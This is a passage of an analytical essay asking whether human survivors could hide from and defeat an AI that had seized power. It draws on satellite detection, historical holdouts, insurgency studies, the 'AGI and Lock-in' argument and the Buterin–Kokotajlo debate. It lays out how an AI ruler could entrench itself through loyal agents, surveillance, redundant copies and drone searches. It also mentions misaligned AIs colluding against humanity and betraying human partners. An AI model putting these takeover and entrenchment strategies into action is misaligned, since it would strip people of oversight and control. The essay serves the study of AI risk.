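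A stored AI wouldn't supply workers. Most adults in a village without tractors have to farm. If four in five of the valley's 150 or so adults do, about 30 are left for everything else, and Hughes took a hundred workers to make pig iron. Robots could do more of the work, but the village can't make the motors, bearings, batteries and chips they need. A stored AI therefore needs a starter set of machines that can make more machines, including their own replacements. Nobody has built such a set small enough to carry into a valley. An AI much more capable than the villagers' copy, which dates from before the takeover, might design one.

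Powering the computers is easier than keeping them working. A laptop running a small model needs tens of watts, which a solar panel or a small turbine in a stream can supply. A server with eight of the processors that run large models needs around ten kilowatts, which is a lot for a village but possible. But batteries wear out within years, fans seize, capacitors dry out, and the flash memory that stores the model slowly loses its charge unless somebody refreshes it. Heat and current gradually damage the chips themselves. Some home computers from the early 1980s still work, but the integrated circuit is less than 70 years old, so nobody has seen one last a century.

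If half the valley's computers, including the spares, failed every 20 years, a hundred would shrink to about three in a century. To have an average of one left after the 575 years in the growth calculation, the villagers would have to start with about 450 million. If half failed every 50 years instead, they would need about 2,900. Real failures wouldn't follow this pattern exactly, but the spares would have to be extraordinarily durable to last as long as the growth takes.

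The alternative is to make new computers before the old ones fail, but simple chips wouldn't be enough. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 100 gigabytes. Intel's 1103, a successful memory chip from 1970, held 1,024 bits. Holding the model would take nearly 800 million of these chips, and a model a hundredth of the size would still need almost eight million. The villagers would have to get most of the way back to modern chipmaking before they could run their adviser on chips they had made.

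If the machines last fifty years, an enclave that began with 1,000 people and grew at 2% a year would have about 2,700 when the last one failed. Those people might be worse off than if they had never had an AI to rely on. Apprentices learn by doing the work, and if the AI had made all the difficult decisions for two generations, people in the enclave would have little practice at making them. The enclave would do better to use the AI as a teacher from the start, for skills that a few thousand people can maintain without it.

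The villagers would also have to trust an AI model from before the takeover. Nobody could be sure that it didn't share the ruler's flaws, especially if both came from the same developer. This uncertainty would matter more as the villagers gave the model more machinery to run.

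## Whether a group could stay hidden while it grew stronger

A village with a forge, a generator and an old AI model still running is stronger than one that only grows barley, but it is also easier to find. Premise (4) requires the group to rebuild without the ruler stopping it, so the ruler must either fail to notice or notice and do nothing. Going unnoticed gets harder as the group grows stronger, because almost everything that makes it stronger uses energy, which ends up as heat.

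### What people give off

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives nearly all of it back as heat, at a rate of

2,000 × 4,184 J / 86,400 s ≈ 97 W.

So a hundred people give off roughly 10 kW, and the valley's three hundred about 30 kW. If each villager burns a tonne of firewood a year, their hearths add another 140 kW or so. This is still very little. The midday sun delivers about 1 kW to each square metre of ground, so the whole village's body heat equals the sunshine on a patch the size of a large room.

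Modern life uses far more energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That averages 2.3 kW of continuous use per person for a population of about 8.2 billion. Ten thousand people would use 23 MW at the world average and about 86 MW at the American rate.

A leading chip factory needs more power than either of those towns. The chair of Taiwan's power company puts the demand at around 200 MW per factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan expects power demand to increase by more than 5GW by 2030*. That figure excludes the other plants a chip factory depends on. Arizona Technology Council's *How will the growing demand for power impact Valley development?* also gives 200 MW for the first phase of the factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned in Arizona.

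A group can move its heat, spread it out or delay its release, but can't make it disappear. Insulation doesn't help for long, because the inside warms up until the heat gets out. Releasing the heat into water works better, but it warms the water. The table shows the effect on a small river carrying 10 cubic metres a second.

| Source of heat | Power | Warming of the river |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of 100 people | 10 kW | 0.0002 °C |
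| 10,000 people at average world energy use | 23 MW | 0.5 °C |
| One leading chip factory | 200 MW | 5 °C |

People also leave signs such as lights, smoke and radio signals. A careful group can do without lamps at night and without radio, though radio silence would also cut it off from other enclaves. But it still needs food. If each villager needs half a hectare for crops and grazing, the village has to work 1.5 square kilometres of land, and its straight furrows and felled trees would stand out in a wild valley.

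### What satellites can already detect

Private companies now sell much of what a searcher would want. On 29 June 2026, the British company SatVu began routine sales of images from its heat-sensing satellite, HotSat-2. According to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), the satellite resolves details 3.5 metres across. At that resolution, a cottage fills a handful of pixels and the villagers' land about 120,000.

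SatVu (2026) advertises that thermal images show the activity inside a site, whereas other satellites show only what is standing there. The first images it published from its HotSat-2 satellite included a Cuban oil refinery. ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026) notes that the satellite photographed the refinery two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude. The company plans ten such satellites, which could image a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. It is less clear whether one of them would detect a hearth under a turf roof, since that depends on how much the fire warms the roof.

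Methane gives a better measure of where the threshold lies, because engineers have tested the detectors against known releases of gas. The Canadian company GHGSat runs satellites that detect methane leaking from individual sites. *Performance validation of the GHGSat Methane Constellation via controlled releases* (Ramier and colleagues, 2026) found that the satellites had an even chance of detecting a leak of 99 kg an hour under typical test conditions. A goat belches about 5 kg of methane a year, so matching that leak would take more than 170,000 goats. When carried on an aircraft, the company's sensor detects a leak of 13.4 kg an hour nine times out of ten, according to EPA's *GHGSat aerial monitoring alternative test method* (2025). Matching that smaller leak would still take over 23,000 goats.

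Industry would be harder to hide, because satellites could easily detect the methane from coal mining on an industrial scale. SpaceQ's *GHGSat 2025 report reveals widespread methane emissions and reporting gaps* gives average emission rates of more than 900 kg an hour for mining sites and more than 1,000 kg an hour for waste sites. These are large modern operations, and a pit dug by a few dozen villagers might leak far less.

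Carbon dioxide is harder to pick out because the air already contains so much of it. McKeever (2025), in *Detection and Quantification of CH4 and CO2 Emissions at the Facility Scale*, expected GHGSat's follow-up satellites to meet a target of detecting sources that emit a million tonnes a year. Ten thousand people who used energy at the world average rate, and got it all from coal, would emit only about 70,000 tonnes a year. A coal-fired power station supplying one chip factory would emit about 1.5 million.

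So these gas detectors would miss the village and might miss a town, but they would probably detect the industry that could make either one dangerous. This comparison understates the villagers' risk of being found, because ordinary photographs already show their fields and a ruler with every factory on the planet could build better detectors than the ones companies sold in 2026.

### What a search would take

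The Earth is large enough to give a small group some hope of staying hidden. Its land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and its oceans more than twice as much. Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar ground. Ramier and colleagues limit their results to targeted observations of known sites rather than surveys of large areas, and they had too little data to model how often the satellites falsely detect a leak.

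False alarms can ruin a search for something rare. Suppose the ruler divides all land into squares a kilometre across, and its detector wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand. A single sweep would produce about 149,000 false alarms and perhaps one real village, and a human intelligence agency might give up at that point.

The ruler could send drones to inspect every square the detector flagged. If 10,000 drones each checked ten squares a day, they would finish the list in a day and a half. Without the detector, the same drones could visit every square kilometre of land on Earth in about four years. A second sweep of flagged squares would be easier than the first, because the ruler would already know the locations of fixed sources of false alarms, such as hot springs.

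Ten thousand drones would be a trivial number for something that runs the world's industry. The cost of searching would therefore protect an enclave only while the ruler was short of machines or busy with a rival, which is most likely in its first years. After that, the villagers would have to hope that it saw no reason to look. (A ruler that thinks the chance of finding anyone is tiny, and the harm they could do tinier still, might not spend even four years of drone time.)

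Depth offers better cover than distance. Rock and deep water block light and almost all radio, and heat takes centuries to seep through 100 metres of solid rock. The same property is a problem for anyone living inside it. Take a round cavern 20 metres across, whose walls are 20 °C warmer than the rock around them. In the long run the rock carries away

4π × 3 W/m°C × 10 m × 20 °C ≈ 7.5 kW,

where the 3 is a typical conductivity for rock. A hundred people give off more than that with their bodies alone. They would have to pump the excess heat out, and a buried town using 23 MW would have to pump out nearly all of it, to somewhere that the ruler might be watching.

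The deep sea is probably the best place on Earth to hide waste heat, because cold water carries it off and dilutes it. But water also carries the sound of machinery a long way. People living there would need working equipment to breathe, and they would have no fields or timber. They could hide more energy use than farmers could, but they would find it much harder to increase their numbers.

### People who hid for decades

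The Lykov family stayed hidden for decades but did not grow stronger. They belonged to a persecuted Russian religious group, the Old Believers, and fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 after a Communist patrol shot the father's brother. Smithsonian magazine's *This Russian Family Lived Alone in the Siberian Wilderness for 40 Years* describes a family of six, more than 150 miles from the nearest settlement, in a district where the authorities had no record of anyone living. They had no guns, bows or radio. When their kettles rusted through, they could replace them only with birch-bark containers, which they couldn't put on a fire. The mother starved to death in 1961 after a June frost killed their garden.

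In the summer of 1978, a helicopter pilot looking for somewhere to land a party of geologists saw the Lykov family's garden, a clearing on a mountainside scored with long dark furrows. Nobody had been searching for the family. Their 42 years of isolation ended because industrial prospecting for iron ore had reached their part of the forest. The valley's people would face the same danger even from a ruler that had never thought about survivors.

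Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, stayed on the Philippine island of Lubang in 1945 with orders to keep fighting, and he did so until 1974. The island is only 30 km by 10 km. *Japanese soldier Onoda hid in jungle 29 years after WWII* (Bend Bulletin, 2014) reports that he and his three men evaded American and Filipino search parties. *Final straggler* (Dash, 2015) describes planes dropping leaflets and patrols calling through loudspeakers, all of which Onoda ignored. He finally came out of the trees to confront Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller who had come looking for him alone and seemed too odd to be part of a trap.

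This is the best case for concealment, but Onoda's band killed about 30 islanders and wounded 100 more, so everyone knew soldiers were out there, even if nobody could say exactly where. One of his men surrendered in 1950, and police shot the other two, in 1954 and 1972. The survivors evaded patrols by moving regularly between temporary camps, which a group with a furnace and a winter's grain could not do. Besides the people they killed and wounded, their military achievements over three decades were burning some rice and killing some cows.

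Two other Japanese soldiers hid more quietly. Shoichi Yokoi lived in a hole in the ground on Guam, a few miles from a major American air base, until 1972, when villagers came across him as he looked for shrimp in a stream. Teruo Nakamura, a Taiwanese recruit, settled alone in the mountains of the Indonesian island of Morotai. He kept a rifle but didn't hunt with it, for fear that someone would hear. He did clear a patch of forest to grow bananas and taro.

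Over the years, pilots from a nearby base logged signs of people in remote parts of Morotai, but the information never left the base. When Onoda's surrender filled the newspapers in 1974, somebody remembered the sightings. Dash says that Nakamura's clearing was then not too difficult to find from the air. So he had stayed hidden for years because nobody passed on what the pilots saw. A ruler made up of many AI systems could have the same fault, if nothing prompted the system that took the pictures to alert the one that guarded against rivals. It seems risky for a hidden group to rely on this for centuries, though, because even today's AI can easily read old logs.

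The bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia was a much larger secret. The Federation of American Scientists says construction began in 1959 and took two and a half years and 50,000 tons of concrete. A front company that nominally looked after the hotel's televisions helped hide the bunker's purpose.

The builders weren't fooled. Futility Closet's *Just in Case* (2019) recounts that one who hauled the concrete told a reporter that the owners "wasn't building it to keep the rain off of them". Another contractor, told that he was working on an exhibition hall, wondered what would be exhibited there after he had installed 110 urinals.

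Accounts differ on when the secret came out because two newspapers published it within days of each other. The Washington Times was first, on Friday 29 May 1992, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker* reports that congressional leaders confirmed the story that day. Ted Gup's much fuller article, which usually gets the credit, ran in the Washington Post's Sunday magazine on 31 May, according to the Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help*. The government took the bunker out of use in 1995.

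The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for more than thirty years before people, not sensors, exposed it. Members of a hidden enclave might guard their secret better, since all their lives would be at stake. But the bunker sat beneath a busy luxury hotel, which provided an innocent explanation for the lorries, the electricity and the staff. An enclave would have no such cover in a world where machines run the economy, because no ordinary human businesses would be left.

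### Known and left alone

The Sentinelese show that people can survive without hiding. They live on North Sentinel, a forested island about 10 km wide in the Andaman Sea, and have met most visitors with arrows. In 2018 they killed an American missionary. India knows where they are and follows a policy of "eyes on, hands off", with an exclusion zone extending 5 km offshore. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Encroaching World Threatens India's Last 'Uncontacted' Tribe* quotes an anthropologist who saw smoke rising from the forest as he landed in 1986.

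India doesn't know how many Sentinelese there are. Government estimates say about 50. The 2001 census counted 39 people, according to *Who are they?*, and the 2011 census counted 15, but nobody went ashore to check every hut for either count. The Week's *Census in Andaman* (2025) reports that officials preparing the next census were considering a "non-invasive thermal census" but hadn't worked out how to do it. So a state with satellites and a coast guard can be unsure of the size of a group it has known about for more than a century, at least when it has decided not to disturb them.

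There are two common explanations for the islanders' good fortune. Down To Earth's *The Sentinelese and other tribes of the Andamans are minuscule in number* says that India has left them alone to protect them from diseases to which they have no immunity. Some researchers think it also helped that their land has little commercial appeal, unlike that of neighbouring peoples, whom outsiders did not leave alone. An AI ruler might share a little of India's concern for them, but it would be more likely to want their land if its factories were spreading everywhere.

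Both explanations assume that the Sentinelese are harmless. Fifty people with bows can kill a trespasser, but they can't threaten India, and its government doesn't have to worry about what they will build next. The villagers would lose that protection as they grew stronger. The ruler could tolerate them while they were too weak to matter, but after that it would have a reason to act, and it could do so long before they were strong enough to win. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* makes this point only in passing, but all of premise (4) depends on it.

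A little notation makes the dilemma easier to see. Let *W* be the strength the group needs to win, *D* the strength at which the ruler would detect it, and *A* the strength at which the ruler would act against a group it knew about. The ruler steps in only when it both knows and minds, so the group can reach *W* undisturbed only if

*W* < max(*D*, *A*).

For a farming village, *D* is close to zero if the ruler is looking, because fields are easy to see. The village's prospects then depend on *A*, which a competent ruler would set far below *W*. A ruler that shared Soares's worry that people left alive might build a rival superintelligence might set *A* very low.

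Treating strength as a single number overlooks that a group could grow stronger by learning, which gives off almost no heat. Three hundred people could spend a century studying the ruler's weaknesses and teaching their children what they had worked out, and satellites would detect no difference. If understanding a weakness were enough to exploit it, *W* could be very low in energy terms. But most plans eventually require people to make something, which is visible.

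### Promises and slow growth

A group might be able to grow stronger if the ruler had promised not to interfere. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* mentions that people might live if the AI ended up caring about them slightly, "perhaps as a result of some sort of deal". An AI might make such a deal before its takeover, while it still needed human help. Nobody could enforce the deal afterwards, so the ruler would keep it only if it valued keeping its word or expected some other power to check whether it had.

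Even a ruler that kept its word might promise little more than to let people live undisturbed in a valley. Redwood Research thinks an AI would lose only a tiny share of its resources by sparing people, but that estimate covers land and delay, not the risk of being overthrown. A careful ruler would promise to spare people only if they stayed weak. It would then want to check that they did, which would be easy if it could watch everyone it knew of.

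The villagers also have a commitment problem, because they could sincerely promise never to build a weapon or a rival AI but couldn't bind their great-grandchildren. A ruler that expects to last ten thousand years would have to consider all the later generations. Even if the present villagers are peaceful, it has a reason to set limits early, while they are easy to enforce. If the ruler promised unconditionally to let the group grow, even until the group could take over, it would in effect be agreeing in advance to give up power.

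The villagers might instead hope that the ruler misjudges them. Stronger powers have let weaker ones catch up before. Britain and France let Germany rearm in the 1930s, partly because they dreaded another war. But Germany already had more than 60 million people and a great industrial economy, so stopping it by force might have meant heavy losses. The ruler would not face such losses in stopping a single valley.

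Slow growth is easy to overlook from one year to the next. A village of three hundred that grows by 2% a year adds six people in the first year, which a good harvest or a mild winter could explain. A human official who compared each year's photograph only with the previous year's might never report anything unusual. An AI ruler that kept its old photographs would see the growth if it compared ones taken many years apart.

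It would have a long time in which to ask. Suppose there were only a 1% chance each year that the ruler noticed the trend and understood it. Over the 575 years that a group of 1,000 might need to reach Stross's 100 million, its chance of going unrecognised would be

0.99<sup>575</sup> ≈ 0.3%.

The true chance is probably lower, because signs of a country of ten million are harder to misinterpret than signs of a village. Building faster, with stored AI and machines in place of people, would shorten the time the group had to stay hidden. But it would also mean running the same mines, furnaces and power stations over fewer years, so the group would give off more heat each year.

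## Whether a small group could defeat an entrenched superintelligence

Suppose the villagers were lucky enough to survive the takeover, raise healthy children for generations and rebuild some industry, and the ruler either didn't notice or didn't mind. Premise (5) then requires them to defeat it. This isn't absurd, since weak groups have overthrown strong governments, but those governments needed people to fight, farm and run power plants, and an AI ruler doesn't.

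### The parts of the capability gap

The capability gap has at least five parts: knowledge, production, force, speed and numbers. A group might catch up in one and still lose because of another.

The ruler starts with nearly everything people ever wrote down and adds its own research. The villagers have only the knowledge they brought with them and still remember. Their one advantage may be that they know about the ruler and it may not know about them. The ruler also has the world's mines, factories and power stations, while the villagers have a forge and a stream. Military strength depends mostly on production, because whoever owns the factories can replace lost weapons.

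A superintelligence's speed and numbers are harder to picture. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts an essay by Vitalik Buterin with comments. Buterin cites the AI 2027 scenario's figure of 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Each copy would do more than six years of thinking in a day. If the villagers spent a 90-day winter on a plan, each copy could do nearly 600 years of thinking in response. Together the copies would do as much thinking as 240 billion people, or 800 million people for each villager.

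These numbers come from a fictional scenario. But even if they are a thousand times too high, the ruler would still have 800,000 thinkers for each villager. Fast thinking does not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, but this limit helps an opponent with its own factories more than it helps a village.

### Why waiting can hurt

A weak group's natural plan is to wait until it is stronger. This works only if it grows faster than its opponent. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, while an economy of robots that build more robots might grow much faster, though nobody knows how much. If the ruler's economy doubled every year, ten years would multiply it by

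2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

An enclave growing at 3% a year would multiply its own by

1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.34.

Two sides that started level would be about 760 to one after a decade.

The villagers don't start level. Even if each of them produced as much as the average person did before the takeover, which is generous to farmers, the old world economy would be about 27 million times the size of theirs. Suppose the ruler took over that economy intact, doubled it every year for ten years, and then stopped growing altogether. At 3% a year, the enclave would draw level after

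(ln 27,000,000 + ln 1,024) / ln 1.03 ≈ 813 years.

The group would then have an economy a thousand times larger than today's, on whatever land the ruler had left it. So the group could catch up by waiting only if the ruler stopped growing very early or decayed.

A ruler that let a valley community grow for that long would probably be damaged or inattentive, and so easier to beat, but very few groups would get that far.

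### The dominant institution

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most careful argument that nobody could overthrow such a power. It examines whether an institution with any set of values could use AI to keep itself in place for millions of years. It assumes only *artificial general intelligence*, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the argument holds even if the ruler is no cleverer than a person.

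Their term for such a power is a *dominant institution*, and it meets three conditions:

1. It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
2. It can produce any number of AI agents that reliably share its goals.
3. It tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible.

An AI ruler is dominant by definition, and it would very likely want to stay dominant, since power helps with almost any goal. It is less certain to have loyal agents. The ruler exists because its makers failed to control what they built, and it might have similar trouble with the AI systems it builds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the ruler could test its agents in simulated crises, reset them often to a state it had already checked, and have many copies vote on important decisions. They think it more likely than not that these methods could practically eliminate any drift in the agents' goals.

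An institution with loyal AI agents doesn't need people's cooperation, because the agents can command its armies, run its administration and produce its energy. A general strike can bring down a human government, but it would make no difference to a ruler that employs no people. Opponents would have to actively harm the ruler, and it could watch for that.

At the extreme, the AI ruler could assign one loyal AI to watch each person at all times. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost from 2022 computer rental prices. About $10 an hour then rented hardware that probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. Renting it around the clock would cost $87,600 a year per person, or about $26 million for the valley's three hundred people. For 8.2 billion people, it would cost about $720 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual output.

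Nobody could have afforded to watch everyone in 2022. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a 300-fold fall, watching everyone would cost about 2% of the world's present output. If the world economy had grown a thousandfold, even the 2022 price would be less than 1% of its output.

No one would be watching a group in a hidden valley, so its prospects would depend on what the ruler controls in the rest of the world. Finnveden and colleagues think universal surveillance is probably unnecessary, although they call this part of their argument more speculative. They suggest that a dominant institution would need to control military capability, people's ability to escape its reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas.

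Military capability matters because a group could gather enough weapons to attack the institution or hold out against it. Finnveden and colleagues expect the ruler to keep a very large military advantage over everyone else. They also think any build-up large enough to threaten that advantage would be easy to detect, even with little surveillance.

A hidden group that escaped to an unclaimed part of space could build a civilization there that eventually threatened the ruler. The group would need a spacecraft, and its descendants would need somewhere to live. This danger would largely disappear once the ruler controlled the accessible resources in space.

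Ideas would help a small group least. A human dictator bans books because soldiers and clerks might read them, but a ruler with loyal machines has little reason to care what farmers believe. Finnveden and colleagues allow two exceptions. Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments. Or the ruler might rely on an AI that was very stable but not the most capable possible, so a better design would be a threat.

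Either exception could give three hundred people a weapon they could make without a factory. But the villagers would have to discover an argument or a design that the ruler's far more numerous researchers had missed, and then get the argument to the right systems or build the design. Their old AI model is unlikely to be the superior AI that the ruler would fear.

### A cheap means of destruction

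A rebel could object that the enclave doesn't need to match the ruler. Destroying something usually takes less effort than making it, and an assassin doesn't need as much money as the king. Perhaps it needs only one cheap, very destructive weapon.

The comparison with a king fails because the ruler need not have a single body or capital. It can keep copies of its software, its records and the machines it needs for rebuilding all over the world. If it has *n* complete sets of these, and an attack destroys each set with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack with a 90% chance of destroying any one set has about a 12% chance of destroying all of 20 sets, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of destroying all of 100. The village has no copies, so the ruler would have to destroy it only once.

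Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the destruction would have to be worldwide. They accept that preventing this might require extensive surveillance, but point out that any civilization that wanted to avoid destruction would face the same problem. Most disasters that could ruin the whole planet for machines would also ruin it for the villagers first, since the villagers need crops and clean air and machines don't.

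Independence is the weak point in this calculation, because copies of the same software can share the same flaw. If there is a chance *c* that a single attack works on every copy at once, the chance of destroying them all becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Making more copies can never bring this below *c*. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about military threats for a closely related reason. They think some hacks might cause worldwide problems where power is centralised, but not where it is spread among many parties.

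The size of *c* depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. AI already helps both. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, teams built AI systems that found flaws planted in widely used software and wrote repairs without human help. Attackers can search for flaws in the same way, but a defender who owns the software can search it before release and fix any flaws found.

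Buterin thinks that defenders will win in the end for this reason. His essay also shows the number of flaws per thousand lines of well-secured code falling over time, though the figures come from an AI-compiled survey. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. He expects serious flaws to persist mainly where people's intentions are hard to specify or where nobody cares much about security. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't remove the critical flaws from their code, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario supposes.

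Buterin was explaining how people might protect themselves from a hostile AI, but after a takeover his reasoning favours the ruler, because it writes the software and has the best tools for checking it. If he is wrong, and even a superintelligence leaves flaws in every copy, the villagers would still have to find a flaw using an old model on a few ageing computers. They would then have to reach the ruler's networks, although their valley had stayed safe by not connecting to them.

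This is still probably the least implausible way for a tiny group to win, because it depends more on knowledge than on production. Nobody knows how small *c* is, and it may not be zero. But stopping every machine for a week would not be enough to win. The group would have to take control of the machines, or disable them for good, before they restarted, and three hundred farmers could do that in only a few places at once.

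### Twelve men in the mountains

Fidel Castro's revolution in Cuba is a good reason not to rule out an enclave just because it is outnumbered. Castro landed with 81 companions on 2 December 1956, and government troops ambushed them three days later. Only twelve survived, according to RAND's *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), and they took refuge in the Sierra Maestra mountains. The Cuban army had 15,000 men, or 1,250 for each survivor. Just over two years later, the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled and Castro's forces entered Havana.

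Castro's men won without destroying Batista's army, and fewer than 300 of its soldiers died in the whole war. Morale in the army was poor because its commanders were corrupt and its soldiers had no proper training against guerrillas. Many soldiers deserted, and some officers joined the rebels. The rebels treated captured soldiers well and gave local people medical care at their camp hospital. They relied on peasants for support and had allies in the cities. The United States, which had armed Batista, stopped supplying him with weapons in 1958 and later withdrew its recognition of his government, and he left Cuba within weeks.

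An AI ruler would have few of these weaknesses. It would have no unpaid conscripts and wouldn't rely on a foreign power for weapons. If the twelve men had faced 15,000 loyal, well-trained soldiers who didn't depend on anyone in Cuba, the soldiers would probably have defeated them in the mountains.

### What the record shows

Castro's case is famous because it is unusual, but insurgents in general do better than one might expect. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) covers 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were ongoing. Paul and colleagues studied 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. Insurgents came out ahead in 31 of the 59 that remained after the study excluded struggles against colonial rule and apartheid, and one unclear case.

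Lists of insurgencies leave out most of the plots that ended with a few arrests, and even the weaker rebels on them usually had help that a hidden group would lack. It would therefore be a mistake to give the villagers even odds based on such lists. The table compares some of the rebels' main advantages with what an enclave might have.

| Advantage | What happened in past insurgencies | What an enclave would have |
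|---|---|---|
| An outside sponsor | Rebels with a state sponsor won two decided cases for every one they lost | No other state, though possibly a rival AI |
| A safe haven | Rebels did better with a refuge that somebody gave them willingly | Its own hiding place |
| Defecting soldiers | Changes in the rate of defection sometimes marked a turning point | None, if the ruler's machines are loyal |
| A half-hearted opponent | Insurgents won all 17 cases in which the government side lacked commitment | Only if the ruler cares little about keeping power |

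Some of Connable and Libicki's firmest evidence concerns sponsors. When a sponsor withdrew completely, the rebels' record fell from two wins per loss to one win per four losses. They stress that their findings are correlations, and a sponsor might well abandon a movement because it is already losing. But Paul and colleagues similarly found that every government that won had substantially reduced the rebels' supply of recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and shelter. Only two governments did this and still lost.

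Nobody sends the valley supplies, so the ruler wouldn't have to cut them off. After a takeover, the only possible sponsor on Earth would be another powerful AI that had escaped the ruler's control or broken with it. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, one reader suggests that a misaligned AI might use humanity's resources to defeat its rivals, in return for a large share of the future, say 80%. Another replies that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful. The first reader was assuming that humanity still had resources to contribute, but the villagers have little to offer beyond barley and potatoes. If their sponsor won, it might also become their new ruler.

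Safe havens don't always protect the people in them either. In Oman in the late 1950s, rebels with Saudi support held the Jebel Akhdar mountains. According to Paul and colleagues, a force of only 1,100 men, 250 of them British, took the mountains in 1959 after using diversions and a decoy parachute drop. The rebel leaders escaped to Saudi Arabia, but an enclave that lost its valley to an AI ruler would have no friendly country to escape to.

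The Darul Islam rebels in West Java are closer to the valley's situation because they had no foreign help. For years they raided villages from mountain bases that the Indonesian army couldn't control. From 1959 the army made local civilians stand side by side around the rebel hills, with bamboo sticks and pots and pans, and signal to the soldiers whenever anyone tried to leave. By 1962 the army had captured and executed the leaders. The army needed a dense population and a good deal of coercion to surround the hills, but an AI ruler could surround a valley with its own machines.

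Defections would be the hardest advantage to reproduce. Castro could appeal to frightened, badly led soldiers who were fellow Cubans. The villagers would have to win over AI systems that the ruler had designed to stay loyal and whose internal workings it could inspect. If it had designed them badly, a disloyal system could help the villagers more than an army of farmers could. But the villagers would have to recognise and trust such a system, and it would need a reason to prefer human rule to its own.

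Some insurgents won because their opponents didn't care enough. As many as 100,000 British soldiers served in Palestine in the 1940s, and the British still gave up, partly because they were less motivated than the insurgents. An occupying power can go home, and an AI ruler might likewise abandon a valley that wasn't worth the trouble, but it would still control the rest of the world. To regain power, the people there would have to make it give up everything.

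In The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013), Christopher Paul, lead author of the 2013 study, writes that every winning government had flexible forces, clear commitment, and success in reducing the rebels' material support, and that no losing government had all three. An AI ruler would probably have all three from the start. Paul adds that no government won unless its forces outmatched the rebels and could make them fight as guerrillas. Meeting those conditions against a village would not be difficult for an AI ruler.

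Repression can help rebels by turning neutral people into supporters who feed, hide and join them. Paul and colleagues found that governments that combined collective punishment with escalating repression lost 23 of 33 cases. But the villagers have no neutral neighbours. If the ruler kept billions of people alive in its cities, they might be outraged by the destruction of the valley, but they would have no arms, and the ruler would no longer need their labour.

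A small hidden group also can't count on wearing the ruler down. The median insurgency in Connable and Libicki's study lasted ten years, and the government's chances rose slightly, if anything, as a war went on. The evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the common belief that rebels win simply by surviving.

Very small forces have also conquered very large states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168. Around the same time, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean with a few ships and a small army. Kokotajlo discussed all three in a 2020 essay as precedents for a takeover by AI. The small side had better technology in each case, including steel weapons, guns and ocean-going ships. Cortés and Pizarro also had many local allies, and European diseases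 killed enormous numbers of their opponents. The villagers are outnumbered as Pizarro was, but the AI ruler has the better technology.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin argues that the size of the gap, which the arguments above take as given, isn't fixed. He describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as a "knob" that people can turn. *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike powers within a few years, while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Buterin finds this inconsistent, because the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

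He wants people to spread defences before any takeover, including cleaner indoor air, fast detection of new diseases, secure software and hardware, and AI that runs on a person's own devices and is loyal to that person. He estimates that better air, early warning and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of an airborne disease by 10 to 20 times. These measures would not guarantee a human victory, but he doesn't think they need to, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly.

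This is an argument from deterrence. Let *q* be the chance that an attack fails and leaves the defenders able to hit back, *L* the loss they could then inflict, and *G* what the attacker gains if it attacks. A cautious attacker holds back if

*qL* > *G*.

Defences spread across many countries raise *q*. They also raise *L* if the defenders have strong AI and industry of their own.

Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than the clean strike in *AI 2027*, and that more time before superintelligence would leave more room for defences. He also agrees that these defences could prevent a single decisive blow, but he doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, he says, it would still have to defeat a huge robot army built in the United States and China.

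He also doubts that there would be a friendly second-strongest AI. In his scenario, the leading developers absorb or outcompete their rivals, and nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He thinks a friendly AI probably couldn't overcome even a six-month lead. Tom Davidson, a commenter, thinks six months would be manageable, since the leading AI would take years to build its physical infrastructure. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, warns that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide what they won.

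Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how concentrated AI will be. If several developers stay close to the leader, and at least one has an AI that people can trust, Buterin's defences could matter a great deal. If one project gets far ahead, or all the leading systems are misaligned, Kokotajlo seems right that filters and secure power grids would not be enough.

### Enclaves formed afterwards

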